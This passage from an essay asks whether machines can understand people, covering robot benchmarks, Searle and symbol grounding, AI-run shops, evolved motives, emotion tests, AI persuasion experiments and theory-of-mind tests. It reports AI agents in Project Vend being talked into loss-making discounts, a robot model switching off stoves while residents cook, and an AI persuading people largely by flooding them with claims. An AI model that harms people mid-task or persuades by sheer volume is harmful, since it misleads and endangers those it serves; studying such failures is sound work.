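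When its reasoning was preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. So a machine without a body can explore an unfamiliar world, infer the goal and reach it efficiently. Astra's notes from the Standard set-up also look quite unlike Dreyfus's picture of expertise, because they record the games' rules and use a compact notation that Astra invented for objects, positions and planned moves.

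But these worlds suit such notation because they consist of discrete cells, follow fixed rules and change only when the player moves. Dreyfus always accepted that programs might master small formal worlds, but he denied that everyday life is one. ARC Prize also notes that the games are not as open-ended as the real world, and it does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

### Robots in kitchens

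Unlike programs that work with text or play turn-based games, robots have to handle objects that slip, grasp them to within a few millimetres, and act while their surroundings keep changing. In the simulated tabletop tasks of *X2Real* (2026), one robot model's success rate fell from 53.9 to 34.3 per cent when conditions differed from those in training. Another, DreamZero, completed under 5 per cent of tasks even in familiar conditions, though it made about a third of the possible progress. The robots often began with a sensible sequence of actions but failed at the last, most precise step.

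General-purpose models have similar trouble when they control robots. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 83 per cent for transporting objects in four simulated household tasks but completed none of them. These results fit a modest version of the argument from skill, according to which reading about a movement does not teach anyone to perform it.

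The stronger version, that bodily skill reveals what matters, has less support. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) tested three systems on a real robot. One of them, π0.5, a model trained to control robots, succeeded in 95 per cent of trials when given direct instructions such as to put the doll in the basket. When the instruction instead described the doll as something a child sleeps with, or the aubergine as an ingredient of ratatouille, π0.5 failed every time. The two other systems succeeded in 90 and 100 per cent of these trials. There were only five trials per task, but the difference was large. π0.5 could handle the doll but lacked the kind of knowledge that text supplies in abundance.

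Developers now combine the two kinds of training. A later model, π0.7, joins a four-billion-parameter language model to a smaller network that generates movements, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the developer's own announcement, claims that the model enabled a new robot to fold laundry although the company had no laundry data for that robot. If other researchers confirm this, a skill learned with one body can carry over to another, contrary to what premise 3 would suggest.

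Some robot failures have little to do with movement. In *HomeLoop* (2026), Google's Gemma model controlled a household robot in simulated homes. It made no forbidden interventions in the main test house, but when the researchers ran a stove task in eight other homes, it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking in seven of them. A scripted program completed the same tasks, so the robot was physically able to do the right thing, but Gemma failed to recognize that the stove should stay on while someone is cooking.

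### Symbols and what they are about

John Searle's Chinese room is an argument about understanding, not about what machines can do. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes out other characters, which native speakers take for the answers of someone fluent in Chinese. He does not understand a word of it. Searle later set out the reasoning in three premises:

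1. Programs operate on symbols by their form alone.
2. Minds have contents, so that their thoughts are about things.
3. Operating on symbols by their form is not enough to give them content.

He concluded that running a program is never enough for having a mind.

The systems reply is that Searle is only one part of the room. A single neuron doesn't understand Chinese either, and the whole system of man, rules and paper may understand it even if he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book, do everything in his head and still not understand. Defenders of the reply say his brain would then be running two minds, only one of which understands Chinese, and that we can't learn about that mind by asking the one that speaks English.

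The story is also hard to imagine accurately. A language model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token, so a person doing one a second would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single token. We have no reliable intuitions about such a process as a whole, so the story gives premise 3 less support, but this does not show that the premise is false.

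Stevan Harnad gave the problem a more practical form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese dictionary would find only more characters in each definition, never the things they stand for. Harnad proposed connecting some words to sensory experience and building the rest from these. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can pick out a zebra after hearing that it looks like a horse with stripes.

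Few words may need this direct connection. Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues (2016), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, found that about 1 per cent of a dictionary's words can define all the others. On this view, a language model may need a camera and some practice using it, but not a lifetime of human experience.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns and begins to answer in place of one of the two people. It can make small talk, but then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks what she can do with only sticks. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus could not help because it had never connected the words to bears or sticks. They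 gave a similar message to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got nonsense.

Current chatbots give usable advice about bears, so GPT-2's nonsense did not show a permanent limit. These chatbots have read far more than two islanders' messages, including many guides to surviving bear attacks. Bender and Koller can reply that the advice still comes from people who knew bears. They define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and a model trained only on words would have to infer that relation without seeing what speakers intend.

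In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill dispute the definition, arguing that much of a concept's meaning consists in its relations to other concepts. People cannot point to a mortgage, but they understand the word because they know how it relates to houses, debts, banks and monthly payments. A neural network may represent the same relations. Whether it does depends on its internal states, so the fact that developers trained it to predict words does not settle the question. A critic can object that relations alone might fit more than one world, which is a serious worry for a handful of words. But the more relations a language contains, the harder it is to find a second world that fits them all.

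Blind people's knowledge of colour shows how much these relations can convey. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Understanding of Color among Sighted and Blind Adults*, found that people born blind were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow. But they reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups thought two bananas were more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations for why things have the colours they do. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, found a comparable result in networks trained only on text, whose internal representations of colour words partly match how people perceive colours as similar or different.

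But people born blind can touch, hear and move, and they learn colour words from others who share their surroundings. Their case shows that people can understand a subject without the sense that seems most relevant to it, but not that a system could understand it with no senses at all. Many current models are no longer limited to text, because developers also train them on images, and train robot models on recordings of movement. This largely meets Harnad's demand, but it does not answer Searle, who said that a camera would only pass more symbols into the room.

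### Nothing to lose

John Haugeland ended *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) by complaining that "computers don't give a damn". He argued that readers of an ordinary story must see why a remark is humiliating or a betrayal unforgivable, and that they see this because they have lives and reputations of their own. What matters in a human situation depends on what people care about, and Haugeland further claimed that only something that cares can keep track of what matters.

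The claim that understanding a situation requires a stake in it needs more support than it usually gets. A hotel porter who doesn't care about a guest can still read the guest's hints, though the porter does know what it is to want something. Chess programs beat opponents who desperately want to win, but the rules of chess define success in advance. A better test would be a long task in which other people want different things and nobody has listed everything that matters.

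Running a shop is such a task. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of the company's model Claude chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers in an office shop. The shop lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. A shopkeeper with her savings in the business would probably have been harder to persuade, as Haugeland's argument suggests.

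The second phase points to a different explanation. Anthropic used newer models, displayed what the shop had paid for each item, and required the shopkeeper to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. To add pressure, the company also appointed a second AI agent as chief executive, with sales targets. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic thought the procedures had helped much more than the chief executive, and suspected many of the errors came from training the models to be helpful. However, the chief executive ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and also had nothing to lose, so this was a poor imitation of a real stake.

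The shopkeeper remained gullible. It believed an employee who claimed, without evidence, that a whole group of colleagues had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. The mix-up ended with the shopkeeper announcing that a staff member called Mihir was the new chief executive.

Later shops have had mixed results. Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, had an agent called Luna open a store in San Francisco. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna hired two people but forgot to schedule anyone for the opening day, then persuaded one of them to come in at the last minute. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days and AI running costs that matched or exceeded the takings on many days. Plenty of cafés fail under owners who care a great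 deal, so without a human manager running a similar café for comparison, we can't tell how much of this is due to the AI.

### Which arguments a test could refute

No test result could refute Searle's argument, because it assumes that the room gives perfect answers. A machine's success or failure at handling dinner parties would therefore neither weaken nor support it. Test results can't refute Bender and Koller's definition of meaning either, but Bender and Koller also used their octopus example to predict what a system trained only on text could not do. At least for advice about bears, better chatbots have made that prediction look wrong.

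The argument from skill is the easiest to test because it implies that machines without humanlike bodies should fail. If robots with wheels and two-fingered grippers learned to help in unfamiliar homes as reliably as people do, a humanlike body could not be necessary. These robots' present failures are weaker evidence for the argument, because lack of practice would also explain them.

Haugeland's argument can be read as a claim about what "understanding" means, with caring as part of the definition, in which case a shop's accounts can't support or refute it. It can also be read as a claim that good judgement requires caring. Agents with nothing at stake should then keep misjudging people even after developers fix their memory, tools and eagerness to please. Researchers could test this second claim by having such agents and human managers run matched shops for several years, with customers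 who try to deceive both.

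## Whether a machine can grasp motives it did not evolve

An agent has to know what other people want, but people often act from motives they don't state or don't recognise. A man who says he is too tired for a colleague's promotion party may be envious. Someone who has lost a promotion to a friend will quickly suspect this. Some sceptics think such insight depends on having the same feelings, which evolution gave to people but not to machines.

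### Responses with an evolutionary history

Evolutionary psychologists explain a response by the problem it would have solved for people's ancestors. In John Bowlby's account of attachment, babies cry when a carer leaves because infants who stayed close to an adult were safer from predators. Disgust kept people away from sources of disease. Jealousy led people to guard their relationships against rivals, and concern for status helped them gain allies, food and mates. Robert Trivers argued that helping a stranger benefits the helper if the stranger later returns the favour, which would explain gratitude, guilt and anger at cheats. These explanations concern why a response exists, not what anyone intends, so a mother can pick up a crying baby without thinking about her genes.

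The responses often extend well beyond the evolutionary problem that is supposed to explain them. Paul Rozin and colleagues found that people were reluctant to eat fudge shaped like dog faeces, although they knew it was fudge. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Many people refuse two pounds out of ten, even from a stranger they will never meet again.

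Researchers dispute some explanations of human motives. In 1992 David Buss and colleagues asked American students whether a partner's sexual or emotional infidelity would upset them more. Sixty per cent of the men chose sexual infidelity, compared with 17 per cent of the women. Buss attributed the difference to natural selection, since only men risk unknowingly raising someone else's child. Ten years later David DeSteno and colleagues found that the difference disappeared when people answered while holding a string of digits in memory, which suggests that deliberate reasoning had produced it. Researchers agree even less about humour. Geoffrey Miller thinks wit evolved to attract mates, while Matthew Hurley, Daniel Dennett and Reginald Adams think amusement rewards the brain for catching its own mistaken assumptions.

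To predict what a jealous person will do, a machine doesn't need to know why jealousy evolved. How widely people share the response matters more. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that complex mental machinery must be nearly universal. Such machinery depends on many genes, and if gene B helps only people who also have gene A, selection barely favours B until A is common. If a response needed six independent genes, each carried by one person in ten, only one person in a million would have all six. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued in *On Universality and Uniqueness* (1990) that evolution produces both this shared human nature and the genetic differences between individuals.

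Kaj_Sotala, in *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, reports a partial objection from Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending. They accept that people have probably had too little time to evolve new complex machinery in the past 50,000 years, but argue that some significant changes have occurred. Simple changes can spread faster, as the ability of some adults to digest milk did. People may also share an emotion without showing it in the same way. Carlos Crivelli and colleagues found that Trobriand Islanders tended to see a threat in the wide-eyed gasp that Westerners take for fear, although *human universal*, an entry on LessWrong, lists six emotions that people in every known culture seem to express with the same faces.

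### Theory or simulation

Philosophers have two main accounts of how people work out what others think and feel. According to "theory theory", people apply an informal theory of how minds work. The neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe, in MIT News, compares this theory to people's model of the physical world. According to "simulation theory", people use their own minds as a stand-in for the other person's, by imagining that person's situation and noticing how they themselves respond. The encyclopedia entry *Simulation Theory* gives "empathy" as another possible name for this.

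Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman introduced different versions of simulation theory in the 1980s. In Goldman's version, people predict a friend's decision by pretending to have the friend's beliefs and desires, using their own decision-making without acting on the result, and attributing that result to the friend. Gordon thinks people start from the world rather than from themselves. In his example from *Rethinking the Simulation Theory* (2025), a woman steps aside because there is a puddle in the path. An observer can explain this by the puddle alone, and needs to consider her beliefs only when something doesn't fit, such as when she walks straight into the puddle. Gordon compares this to video compression, which treats each frame as a copy of the last except where something has changed.

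There is evidence for both accounts. Andrew Calder and colleagues described a man with brain damage who found disgusting scenarios less disgusting than other people did and was unusually bad at recognising disgust in faces and voices. Simulation theory predicts this pairing. But Marina Bedny, Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Saxe found that people born blind use much the same brain regions as sighted people when they think about what someone else has seen, though they have no experience of seeing to base a simulation on. People may well combine the two methods.

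Heal's argument for simulation starts from the difficulty that stopped Dennett's robots. Suppose Ann wants to predict what Tom will do when he learns that the last train home is cancelled. He may think of his sister who lives nearby, his meeting at eight or his nearly flat phone. To predict this from a theory, Ann would need general principles stating which of Tom's thousands of beliefs bear on a cancelled train, and nobody has such principles. Heal argues that Ann doesn't need them, because she can think about the cancelled train herself, and what strikes her as relevant will probably strike Tom too.

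This argument does not count against machines in particular. A program that could tell what matters when a train is cancelled could use the same ability to predict Tom. Heal also limited her claim to thoughts that follow intelligibly from other thoughts. Tom's idea of ringing his sister follows from what he believes, but his reluctance to eat the fudge does not, since he believes it is perfectly good. To predict that reluctance by simulation, Ann has to be capable of disgust.

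### The sceptical argument

The case against machines therefore rests on evolved responses, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. People have many such responses, which nobody could deduce from general principles.
2. People predict these responses in others mainly by having them too.
3. A machine does not have them.
4. So it must learn each one from outside, as a fact about people.
5. There are too many responses, with too many triggers, to learn them all in this way.
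6. So a machine will misread some people whom almost any human being would understand.

Yudkowsky supports premise 2 in *Sympathetic Minds*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He argues that a brain is too complex for anyone to work out a theory of it from scratch in a lifetime. People can predict one another only because their brains are similar, so one person can put their own brain into a state like the other's. He calls this "empathic inference". In *Empathic Inference*, joaolkf adds that the method doesn't reveal the mechanism behind a reaction, so someone who predicts jealousy well this way may be unable to explain it.

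However, Yudkowsky rejects the conclusion. He writes that empathy "is not the only possible way" to predict other minds, because an AI could build a separate model of a person without putting itself into that person's state. For example, a machine that wants only to make paperclips and regards people as devices with buttons could learn which buttons make them friendly while feeling nothing for them. He distinguishes empathy, which predicts a feeling, from sympathy, which shares it, and thinks a machine could do without both.

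Some AI researchers question premise 3 because they think a system that learns to value its own good states will also value similar states in others, unless something prevents it. *Against empathy-by-default* disputes this view. One difficulty for the view is that a system that is rewarded for its own meals but not for anyone else's can learn to tell the two apart.

Premise 5 looked stronger a few years ago. Cuzzolin, Morelli and colleagues (2020), in *Knowing me, knowing you*, imagined children walking to school who spot an ice-cream van and dash across the road. A self-driving car that only extrapolated from their past movement would not predict this. They also cited a network that needed 32 million examples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old baby. A baby learning in that way would need about 175,000 labelled examples a day. They proposed that engineers build something like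 human simulation into machines, assembling a model of each kind of person from reusable parts.

### What people have written down

Language models learn about human motives from text. People have written a great deal about envy, grudges and embarrassment in novels, letters to advice columns and arguments on the internet. A network trained to predict this text doesn't have to feel envy to learn how envious people tend to behave.

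A machine also doesn't have to learn each response separately, as premise 4 implies it must. Someone who had never felt disgust, but had read that people avoid fudge shaped like faeces, could guess that people would also refuse soup from a brand-new bedpan.

But people don't write much about motives they fail to notice or are ashamed of, and they often misidentify the motives they do write about. The sceptic's best remaining cases are responses that most people have but few have described. These are hard to test, because a researcher who writes one down as a question has usually included clues to the answer.

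Learning every response from text would give a model only knowledge of the motives. It would have a motive only if it acted on that motive when nobody had asked it to describe or imitate a person.

### Emotional-intelligence tests

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five standard tests to six models, including ChatGPT-o1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each model took each test ten times. The researchers compared the models' scores with those of the people, mostly students, who took part in the tests' original validation studies.

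| Test | What the test-taker chooses | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | The most effective action for someone who is upset | 78% | 52% |
| STEU | The emotion someone most likely feels, or its cause | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | The two emotions in a longer story | 85% | 67% |
| GECo Regulation | Helpful thoughts when upset at work | 86% | 56% |
| GECo Management | What to do about another person's emotion at work | 75% | 45% |

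In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker has to say whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The models averaged 81 per cent across the five tests, compared with 56 per cent for people.

The models may have seen some of the questions in training, because the full item lists of the first three tests are publicly available. But the GECo Regulation items are under copyright, and the models' lead was larger on that test than on any of those three, so memorised answers probably don't explain the whole result. A bigger limitation is that psychologists chose the right answers using expert judgement for one test and published theories of emotion, coping and conflict for the others. A high score therefore shows that a model agrees with psychologists about what people typically feel and what usually helps.

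Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of the tests, with its own answer keys, and gave both versions to 467 people. On average the two were equally difficult, with scores of 62 per cent on the originals and 63 per cent on the new versions. But some individual tests differed widely, with people scoring 93 per cent on ChatGPT's version of STEM, compared with 69 on the original, and only 47 per cent on its version of GEMOK-Blends, compared with 68. The model was evidently better at writing plausible emotional situations than at controlling their difficulty.

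Scores on the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale, another common measure, are easier to misread. The scale awards points for describing distinct and mixed feelings, not for being right about them, so it suits a system that writes fluent and detailed answers. In *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*, ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard each scored 97, compared with averages of about 56 for French men and 59 for French women.

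Short stories about invented people also leave out most of what makes real people hard to understand. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 interviewed people to assess their personalities. Its assessments correlated with standard questionnaires at 0.44 at best, so they accounted for about a fifth of the variation between people (0.44² ≈ 0.19).

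The tests are good evidence that models know a lot about common motives, but no evidence that models have those motives, because a test-taker can pick "relief" for Alfonso without ever having felt it.

### Changing people's minds

Persuasion involves real people, who can refuse to change their minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group instead chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

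AI shifted opinion by about 13 points compared with this control. Randomly chosen members of the public shifted it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. Some of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. When they returned, they shifted opinion by 9.7 points, still about four points less than the AI in that experiment.

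The AI's lead seems to have come mostly from how much information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Across all the groups, persuasiveness closely tracked the number of checkable claims, and tracked the number of accurate ones less closely. The restriction also lowered people's ratings of how much they had learned by about 12 points, but lowered their ratings of how well they felt understood by only 7.

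In the last experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The researchers had again told the AI to give concrete facts, this time about what donations achieve. Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on every question, including empathy, though the ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

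In follow-ups five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations.

These experiments do not show that the AI had any of the motives it appealed to, and they are weak evidence that it understood the motives of the people it was talking to. A leaflet full of facts can change people's minds without being tailored to any of them. The restricted AI did match very skilled debaters, so it must have chosen its arguments well, but it may have chosen arguments that work on most people. Researchers could test whether it understands individuals by keeping the number of claims fixed and comparing arguments chosen for the person in the conversation with arguments chosen for someone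 else.

### Expecting people to be rational

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and colleagues compared models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus with a large set of real choices between gambles, and found that the models systematically overestimated how rational people are. Offered £40 for certain or a 50 per cent chance of £100, a person who maximised expected value would take the gamble, which is worth £50 on average (0.5 × £100), but many people prefer the certain £40. The models' answers were closer to expected value than real choices were, both when they predicted people's choices and when they simulated them.

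The same models did much better at inferring what someone wanted from their choices. Their inferences correlated strongly with people's, because people interpreting behaviour also assume that others act rationally. So the models had learned how people explain one another better than how people choose, as one would expect if their knowledge of motives came largely from what people have written. The experiment used models from 2024, so it does not show that the error is permanent, though more recent digital twins show similar hyper-rationality.

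Models may also underestimate how often people behave selfishly. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that groups of models cooperate more than groups of people and vary less. A simulated village with few cheats would be a poor place to study anger at cheating. But both results concern whether models know about human motives and use that knowledge, which a model could do without sharing the motives, for example by predicting every bad bet correctly without being afraid of losing anything.

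### Choosing what to learn

Few experiments let a model decide what to aim for. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five models in a potion-brewing game. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions, guessed which two or four ingredients to add and in what order, and learned whether the recipe had worked. Some recipes helped with others. The game ended with a surprise test on all of them. Nobody had paid the human players to learn the recipes, so their efforts came largely from their own interest.

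The researchers measured the variety of a player's choices by their entropy:

H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub>

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the share of turns on which the player chose potion i. A player who always chose the same potion would score 0, and one who chose all six equally often would score 1.79.

| | Chose the same potion again | Variety of choices | Correct while choosing freely | Correct on the surprise test |
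|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 1.67 | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 1.51 | 70% | 99% |
| Centaur | 35% | 1.41 | 26% | 17% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 0.20 | 68% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 0.12 | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 0.12 | 7% | 16% |

GPT-5 typically found one easy potion recipe and repeated it, so it succeeded often but learned almost nothing else. People moved on to other potions, failed more often and learned more. Centaur, the model fine-tuned on people's choices, varied its potions but learned few recipes.

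GPT-5 may have attempted so little because it ran with minimal reasoning, but when the researchers had it reason step by step, it repeated itself even more, on 98 per cent of turns, and its test score rose only to 32 per cent. Telling it to behave like the human participants, who were university students, also changed little. A model that knew how students play could have imitated them without sharing their curiosity, so this failure concerns what the model knew about human motives as well as whether it had them. GPT-5.4 later played the game on screen, as people had, and also tended to repeat its choices, whether or not they worked.

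Gemini 2.5 Pro's behavior is harder to interpret. It repeated potions about as often as people did and learned nearly all the recipes, although its runs varied less than the human players did. We can't tell from its choices alone whether it was doing something like exploring out of interest or treating the game as an assignment to master every potion.

Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, hold that the motivation behind even advanced AI systems lies in the people who train and use them. On that view, Gemini's exploration would reflect what Google rewarded. But people's curiosity also has an outside source, natural selection, so a motive's origin cannot settle whether a system has it. Better evidence would be a tendency to explore that persisted across unrelated tasks, even when exploring put the model at a disadvantage. Molinaro and colleagues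 gave the models a second, quite different task, and Gemini again showed biases similar to people's, but exploring did not put it at a disadvantage in either task.

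## Tests of whether machines track what people believe

Predicting what people will do requires knowing their beliefs as well as their motives, because people act on what they believe, and they are often wrong. An envious man will still go to a party if nobody has told him that it celebrates his rival's promotion. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from these. They usually test it with stories about someone who is mistaken.

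### The false-belief task

In the best-known story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child hearing the story has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the basket. Three-year-olds tend to say the box, where the marble is, and most children start to answer correctly at around four. In another version, the unexpected-contents task, a child finds sweets in a crayon box and has to say what someone who hasn't looked inside will expect to find.

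The task works because Sally is mistaken about where the marble is. If Anne had left it alone, a child could answer correctly by saying where it is, without considering Sally. Once Anne has moved it, the child has to set aside what she herself knows. The child has probably never heard the story, so she is unlikely to be repeating an answer she has learned.

A language model has probably been trained on many versions of Sally's story, often with the answer and a psychologist's explanation attached. It could learn that in such stories the person who left looks where the object was before they left. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) add, in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, that the task is hard for people because their own view of the world gets in the way. A system with no view of its own might pass it easily for reasons that have little to do with understanding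 Sally.

Learning from text does not by itself disqualify a model, since children may learn about beliefs partly from language too. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes a way to test this idea. Researchers measure how strongly a language model favours one answer over the other:

log-odds = ln(p(basket) / p(box))

A model that gave "basket" a probability of 0.6 and "box" 0.2 would have log-odds of ln 3, or about 1.1. If such log-odds fully accounted for people's answers, exposure to language could be enough to explain how people track what others believe. Trott and colleagues (2026) tested this with 41 openly available models in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. Larger models were more sensitive to what a character would know, but the statistics of language did not fully account for people's answers. People therefore seem to draw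 on something else, perhaps experience outside language or an innate ability.

### Popcorn in a chocolate bag

The psychologist Michal Kosinski started the current debate in February 2023 with *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. He reported that an early version of GPT-3 solved about 40 per cent of 40 false-belief tasks, about as many as children aged three and a half. He also reported that a later version solved 70 per cent, about as many as six-year-olds, and that GPT-3.5 solved more.

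Nobody had trained the language models to track what people believe. In *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability* (2025), Kosinski told PsyPost that such models are "in essence, models of the human mind". He argued that they could not predict what people write without modelling the psychology behind it. However, they may be able to predict much of the same text from simpler patterns.

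In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, but she reads the label. When asked to continue the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99 per cent. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes out, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would look in the basket.

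The psychologist Tomer Ullman responded within weeks. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), he made small changes to the same stories that removed the reason for the character's mistake. GPT-3.5 mostly answered as if the stories had not changed.

| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's wrong answer | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
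| Sam can't read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend Sam trusts has told her it holds popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks the cat is in the basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is in the basket | 99% |

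Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than the average score. If a machine gets a hundred multiplications like 5 × 5 right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply.

Still, these were a few hand-picked changes to two stories, and the results could depend on trivial details. When the test sentence about the transparent bag ended "She loves eating", GPT-3.5 favoured the correct answer, popcorn. An earlier version of the paper had reported that the model got this sentence wrong too, but Ullman traced the error to an extra space in the prompt. He chose not to publish a larger set of alterations because developers could train models on it without making clear what the models had learned.

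Kosinski then made his test much stricter. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* uses 40 tasks, each made up of eight stories. In one story, a person holds a false belief. In three closely matched stories, the person doesn't hold it because they look inside, the label is correct, or someone tells them the truth. The other four repeat these with the contents and label swapped. Each story has two questions, and a model must answer all 16 correctly to solve the task. If its errors were independent, a model that answered 90 per cent of questions correctly would solve only about a fifth of the tasks (0.9<sup>16</sup> ≈ 0.19).

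The GPT-3 version that had solved 70 per cent of the original tasks solved only 10 per cent in a revised version of the study, according to *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*. In the final version, GPT-3.5 solved 20 per cent and GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, a score Kosinski again compared to that of six-year-olds. GPT-4 could therefore usually handle changes that GPT-3.5 usually could not, such as letting Sam look inside or telling her what was there.

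Kosinski concluded that psychologists must either accept that models which pass these tests have a theory of mind or question tests they have used on children for decades. Ullman rejected that choice. People judge understanding partly by how someone arrived at an answer, as Block argued with his lookup table. A test that gives good evidence about a child can therefore give poor evidence about a network that has read far more.

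### People take the same tests

Ullman had assumed that his changes would not trouble anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues tested 757 people, who failed on half of the altered stories. GPT models also did badly, but the human result makes their failures harder to interpret. People may have skimmed a familiar kind of story, or not considered that someone can see through transparent plastic. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) rewrote the transparent-container story piece by piece and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees such a container will recognise what is in it. A model could lack this common sense about objects and still keep track of beliefs well.

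In the main part of their study, Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with 250 people on five kinds of test. Each model took each test in 15 separate chats, and the researchers wrote new items for every test that was already public. The people and all three models scored close to perfect on the false-belief test. GPT-4 did better than people at understanding irony, hints and stories about topics such as misdirection, but worse at recognising a faux pas.

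In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round and calls them horrible. The test-taker has to say whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 recognised that the remark would hurt Jill, but it usually answered that the story didn't say what Lisa knew. When the researchers asked instead which was more likely, it chose the right answer every time. It had drawn the inference but usually did not state it outright, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it to avoid unsupported claims.

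LLaMA2-70B was almost perfect on the original question, but the correct answer was always "no", so a model that assumed everyone was ignorant would get full marks. The researchers wrote new versions in which the remark suggested that the speaker did know, or gave no clue either way, and tried them on another 900 people. GPT-4, which had appeared to fail the original question, changed its answers with the story much as people did. LLaMA2-70B's answers did not differ reliably between stories that gave no clue and stories that implied knowledge.

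By 2026 researchers were testing models that reason at length before they answer. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude, Grok 4 and others older tests, along with new stories based on Ullman's alterations, because the models could have seen his in training. The reasoning models were consistently less sensitive to changes in wording and story. De Haan and colleagues think these models find the right answer more dependably but have not acquired a new way of thinking about minds. That is still an important improvement for someone who wants to rely on the answers, and it means Ullman's examples no longer show how the best models behave.

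### Mary and the mouldy crisps

Most tests ask directly what a character knows or believes. In ordinary life nobody asks this, and people have to take others' beliefs into account without a prompt. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, built a test of the difference from 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. There are three questions:

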